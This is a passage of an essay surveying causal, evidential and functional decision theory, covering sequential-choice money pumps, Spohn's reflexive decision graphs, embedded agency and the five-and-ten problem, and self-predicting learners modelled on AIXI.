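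By this standard, the buyer has done nothing wrong. Since he would buy a box on Tuesday, paying $0.20 on Monday is better than not paying. Refusing both offers is the best sequence, but he can't choose it on Monday. Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from his account of options. If an agent can choose only her present decisions, a series of bets that loses money over time doesn't show that she is irrational.

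This reply is consistent, but some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those and ignore this one. The reply also doesn't help with Tuesday's sale taken alone, where the buyer makes one choice, under his direct control, and loses $0.25 on average. A causal decision theorist has to defend that purchase or explain why CDT doesn't recommend it.

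In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz takes the second course. He thinks an act should maximise expected utility by the agent's credences at the time of choice, not her credences before deliberating. A buyer who is about to buy a box expects it to be empty, so he can't rationally buy it and should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

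If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. In that case, Schwarz thinks paying on Monday may be reasonable for someone who expects to buy a box "stupidly". The buyer would again be in the professor's position, planning around a weakness. But he would have no clear advice for Tuesday, when buying nothing would obviously have been safe.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might use several sets of credences at once, one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second box is probably empty. If he judges each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value, he buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is $1,000 better under every set.

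They also consider a version of CDT that resembles resolute choice, on which the agent follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision. The buyer then refuses to pay on Monday, because he would do better to buy nothing on either day, whatever is in the boxes. He may still buy a box on Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so a policy of buying the box he expects to contain more money seems to him worth at least $0.50. To avoid buying a box, he would need to have committed himself before Sunday.

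This version also lets irrelevant choices change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Her first decision comes before the examination, so she should follow the policy she would have chosen then and take one box. If she had no decision to make on Thursday, her first decision would come after the examination, and she should take both boxes.

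Schwarz discusses a case from a 2021 paper by Gallow that threatens his own version of CDT as well. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, going from A to B, B to C or C to A. A reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one.

Suppose the agent has taken A and can pay $60 to swap it for B. If she is going to swap, B probably contains nothing and A probably contains a debt of $100, so swapping is better by $40 after the fee. If she is going to keep A, it probably contains nothing and B probably contains $100, so swapping is again better by $40. Swapping is therefore the only ratifiable choice. She pays the $60 and probably ends up with an empty box, whereas an evidential decision theorist would have kept A and lost nothing.

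Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who ruin a shared pasture by each doing what is best for himself. Schwarz objects that this can't happen among people who all want the greatest total benefit, and at both stages this agent wants only the most money overall. He thinks the set-up favours evidential decision theorists, as Newcomb's problem does. If the agent follows CDT, the predictor expects her to swap and puts a debt in the box she takes first, whereas that box is empty if she follows EDT.

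Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* tests the boundary between present and later choices more directly. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent can take either box now, or she can take $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan that is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted which box she will end up with, and the million is in the other one.

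If she considers choosing now, she must think at least one of the boxes has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing the million, so on CDT taking that box is worth at least $500,000. If she considers waiting, she has to predict her later choice, which the scan has probably predicted too, so she has a 1% chance of winning the million. Waiting is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. CDT therefore recommends choosing now and turning down the free $1,000, but people who choose at once win only $10,000 on average.

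Judging each choice separately doesn't answer this objection, because turning down the $1,000 is a single choice under her direct control. She can reply that if she waits, she will probably choose the empty box, while now she can still pick the one that looks more likely to be full. But the scan is just as accurate about the choice she makes now, so by waiting five minutes she would lose only the chance to treat that choice as independent of the scan.

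## Can the agent be put inside its own model of the world?

The scan in Ahmed's case succeeds because the agent's choice has causes that someone else can observe. Under CDT, she ignores those causes when she compares her acts. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to include them by giving the agent a model of the world that contains her own decision or the process that produces it.

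### The decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976. Two-boxers usually excuse ending up poor by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn had come to think that this sounds "self-pitying".

He distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem shows the act, the prediction and the money. A *reflexive decision graph* also shows the decision, with an arrow from it to the act.

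Eells had already drawn a diagram of this kind in 1982, in which an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown factor and makes the decision the common cause of the act and the prediction.

Suppose the predictor detects the agent's decision correctly 99 per cent of the time. Deciding to take one box is then worth $990,000, and deciding to take both is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here the agent reaches them by causal reasoning alone, because her decision influences what the predictor does.

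Spohn makes the same point with smoking. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, someone with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not want to smoke and so would not smoke.

If we remove the decision from Spohn's diagram, the act and the prediction remain correlated, and he draws an arrow from the act to the prediction to represent this. The arrow stands only for the missing common cause, although it seems to run backwards in time. He therefore gives weight to a correlation only when the agent's own decision produces it, while an evidential decision theorist gives weight to any correlation with the act.

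The argument works best for the toxin puzzle, where the agent has to decide in advance. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An agent who is decided in this sense before midnight gets the money and drinks the toxin the next day without reconsidering.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent usually starts deliberating only once she is in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to her, just as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

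It does seem weak. If the agent finds she was already committed, she has nothing left to decide. If she still has a decision to make, it comes too late to influence the prediction, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A two-boxer can therefore accept Spohn's diagram for people who decide early but deny that it applies to anyone still making up her mind.

This model also leaves out part of the agent. The decision in the diagram includes her view of the boxes and the money, but not her view of herself as having it. Spohn thinks any model of a person reflecting on her own state of mind has this limit.

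### A hidden state behind acts and observations

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish two ways of modelling an agent. In a *dualistic* model, the agent affects its environment only through its acts, and the environment contains no other information about it. Such a model is accurate for a chess program. In a *physicalistic* model, the agent is part of the environment, which has a hidden state, s, containing facts about the agent that the agent can't observe.

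The hidden state may influence both the agent's act, a, and its next observation, or *percept*, e. The probability of all three together is

P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s and a).

An act can therefore be a means to one thing and a sign of another. For instance, looking at cat pictures online is a way to put off work, but it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

To predict the next percept, a CDT agent weights the hidden states by P(s), while an EDT agent weights them by P(s | a). Everitt and colleagues then consider an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result. Under EDT, such an agent has to settle how much of its own behaviour to treat as evidence. It could use only its next act or its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

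In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If he doesn't, he may later meet a kitten and decide whether to stroke it. Stroking the kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so if he follows evidential decision theory (EDT), he will leave the kitten alone.

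Suppose he is sure to meet a kitten, half of all people have the parasite, and 80 per cent of those with it would stroke the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. If he treats only his next act as evidence, his credence that he has the parasite is still 0.5 when he considers seeing the doctor. If he treats his whole policy as evidence, his plan to leave the kitten alone lowers this credence to 0.2 before he meets it. He may then decide that the doctor isn't worth the fee.

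CDT has only one version for sequences of acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the whole policy from outside gives the same probabilities for the next percept as setting only the next act. Setting the policy from outside cuts the arrows from the hidden state to the later acts, so those acts are no longer evidence about the hidden state, and they come too late to influence the next percept.

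But CDT's advice depends on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, we would normally include whether the opaque box is full. Suppose we use a single hidden state and treat the contents of the box as a chance result that follows the act. If we keep the probabilities of acts and percepts the same, the agent finds the million 99 per cent of the time when it takes one box, and CDT now recommends taking one box. EDT's advice doesn't change. A causal decision theorist will reply that this model gets the order of events wrong, but she needs to know the causal facts first to see that. Everitt and colleagues say that what belongs in the hidden state is, in general, an open question.

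Their model also keeps part of the separation between agent and world. The agent follows a fixed policy, yet its model must assign every act a positive probability in every hidden state, because otherwise the agent couldn't consider acts it won't take. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that in their formalisations of CDT and EDT, the agent doesn't model itself as part of the environment. If two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, their choices match as a matter of logic, and a causal diagram has no arrow for that logical link.

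### Where does the act begin?

Each of these diagrams represents the act as a single point. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that a sufficiently detailed description of the world would have no such point, only the activity of many neurons or transistors. Anyone who applies CDT has to decide which part of this activity counts as the act. This is easy when a person picks up a box, but harder when a program spreads itself across several machines.

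A 2002 experiment shows how the boundary between agent and world can end up in the wrong place. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up oscillations from nearby computers. Someone listing the circuit's inputs beforehand would probably have left out those radio signals.

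Soares and Fallenstein also consider an agent that might overheat, where some acts require more computation than others. Suppose that a simple act has utility 5 and a more careful one has utility 8, but that working out how to do the careful one gives the processor an even chance of overheating, which reduces utility by 10. The careful act then has an expected utility of 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3, which is less than 5. But because the heat comes from the computation that leads to the act, an agent that intervenes only on the act holds the heat fixed, and the careful act looks better by 3.

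Holding the heat fixed is right if the computation is over. The agent needed to consider the heat earlier, when it could still choose whether to do the computation, but making that choice also takes computation. A graph like Spohn's might help, because the decision could cause both the act and the heat. We would then have to draw a boundary around the decision instead. Soares and Fallenstein think causal diagrams may be able to represent such cases, but that it isn't yet obvious how.

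### An agent inside its environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the general problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. The game turns a series of button presses into a series of images, so he can compare what different presses would produce. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her choice is one of the facts about that world, and she will make only one choice, so it is unclear what she is comparing it with. She is also smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She has no fixed set of inputs and outputs. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can study and alter herself.

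Emmy's difficulty can arise even in a trivial choice, which Demski and Garrabrant call the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It is a program that has its own complete code and a complete description of its world. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

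We would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10. But consider the statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. I will find the proof, and because $5 is more than nothing, I will take the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because I take the $5 and get $5.
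4. The second half is also true, because I don't take the $10.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The last step uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If we can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then we can prove S itself. The agent has just proved that conditional, so S has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense of "if", but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer won't help, because the proof is valid.

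A causal decision theorist can say that the agent is using the wrong kind of "if", since it would have got $10 if it had taken the $10. But to use the counterfactual "if" instead, the agent has to suppose that its code produced an output different from the one it provably produces. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logically impossible suppositions. The small miracles in Lewis's account, for example, break only laws of nature.

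We might redesign the agent to look for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds. It would take the $10 in this case, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 brings $10. But misleading proofs like the proof of S can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent may find a misleading proof first.

Using probabilities instead of proofs raises similar problems. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it can't calculate what to expect given that it does, because the formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Leaving the agent slightly uncertain makes the calculation possible but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may avoid the right-hand path because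 it associates going right with being damaged. CDT can deal with this example because going right wouldn't cause the damage.

Another remedy is to make the agent choose at random now and then, so that it learns what each act leads to. But it learns what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer won't hire someone who plans to steal, but she can't foresee a random theft, so a random theft might be profitable. An applicant who learned about stealing from random thefts would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about stealing on purpose.

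Soares and Fallenstein describe another way of using proofs that avoids the trap. The agent starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some act leads to it. If it finds one, it does that act. Otherwise it tries the next-best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it quickly proves that taking the $10 brings $10. Suppose it first proved that it would never take the $5. It could then also prove "if I take the $5, I get $10", so it would take the $5 and contradict its own proof. This can't happen if its system of arithmetic is consistent.

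The guarantee applies only when the procedure is making its own choice. Suppose we use it to find the best option for a device that always outputs "Low", where "High" would be worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The procedure can prove that the device doesn't output "Medium", so it can also prove "if the device outputs 'Medium', the result is worth 3". It may therefore pick "Medium" as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. If it doesn't, we need a way to tell which fixed computations have options.

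### Changing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the agent as a computation, but they use causal diagrams instead of proofs. In functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, twins who reason the same way carry out the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate", they both cooperate. The theory therefore recommends cooperating, which brings each twin $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

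EDT also recommends cooperating, but it disagrees with functional decision theory when a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither influences the other. They say that two things *subjunctively depend* on a computation if both carry it out. A prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's procedure if the predictor has an accurate model of that procedure.

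In CDT, an act's value is its expected utility when we set the act from outside. In functional decision theory, it is the expected utility when we set the output of the agent's decision procedure, given her beliefs and what she has observed. Written with the do-operator, the two values are

- CDT: E(U | do(act = a))
- functional decision theory: E(U | do(output of the procedure = a)),

where E(U | …) means the expected utility under that supposition.

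| | What the agent imagines changing | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | her act | the effects of the act |
| Spohn's version of CDT | her decision | the act and anything else the decision causes |
| Functional decision theory | the output of her procedure | whatever carries out or models the procedure |

In Spohn's account, the decision is an event, so it has to happen before the prediction to influence it. Functional decision theory treats the decision as the output of a procedure, which has no date, any more than the sum of two numbers does. A functional decision theorist can therefore start deliberating in front of the boxes and still take only one box, without claiming that she was committed to it all along.

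In exchange, she needs an account of what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output. If her procedure outputs "cooperate" in a given situation, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem can work out exactly what it will do.

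Their formula avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a diagram of what depends on her procedure. We can draw one in simple cases. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, the agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, 3 if only the opponent does and 0 if only she does. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so she should cooperate.

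The diagram is much harder to draw when the opponent runs the same procedure in another programming language, or relies on a rough model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependences from observation may be the theory's largest open problem. A causal decision theorist also has to judge what depends on what, but she can use experiments to identify causes.

Knowing that outputs are linked may not settle who should adapt to whom. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a person, and the other is a program that can simulate her perfectly and chooses by a closely related theory. Knowing this, she writes 9. The program predicts her choice and does best by writing 1, so it earns less than she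 does because it is better at predicting.

Functional decision theory can also recommend a loss that the agent knows about. If she can see $1,000,000 in one transparent box and $1,000 in the other, she should still leave the $1,000, according to the theory. She imagines changing her response to seeing two full boxes, and the predictor filled the large box because of that response. The philosopher William MacAskill attacks this kind of advice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, and Schwarz criticises it with his example of the man who would be happier childless.

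Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can tell 99 per cent of the time whether she is lying. Suppose being left to die is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. An agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. But once she reaches the city, paying gains her nothing, so she won't pay if she follows either CDT or EDT.

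Many people think that she should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the case is equivalent to the one with transparent boxes. They acknowledge that people may be reacting to the betrayal of someone who saved her life. That seems likely to explain much of the difference in how people react to the two cases, since the agent owes nobody the $1,000 in the box. The averages also compare kinds of agent before the ride, while the critics ask about an agent who is already safe in the city and has only her $1,000 to lose.

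### Agents that predict themselves

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead design agents that consider *universes*, which include the agent as well as its surroundings. The agent predicts both its next observation and its next action.

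Because the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are connected, it can treat its own act as evidence about other agents. It then chooses as EDT recommends and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

The main results require a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent initially gives some probability to the universe it is really in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents then come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts are correlated with those of the others. Each agent's predictions also converge on the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and changing.

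A grain of truth is hard to achieve, because each agent's possible universes must include the other agents, who are themselves considering universes that include it. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that meet this condition using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. These agents can predict one another without an endless regress. But they do so by considering complete universes, which Emmy can't do because she is smaller than her world.

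Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their idealised agents will expect some similarity between themselves and their surroundings. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with several different agents, so an agent that favours simple universes gives more weight to the universe with similar agents. It therefore has a reason to expect others to act as it does. A causal decision theorist can accept that reason and still defect, as she does against her twin.

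The equilibrium also depends on what the agents believe about acts they don't take. An agent's predictions may match everything it observes and still be wrong about an act it never tries. For example, an agent that always takes the $5 could predict its own behaviour and winnings perfectly, but be wrong about what it would have won by taking the $10.
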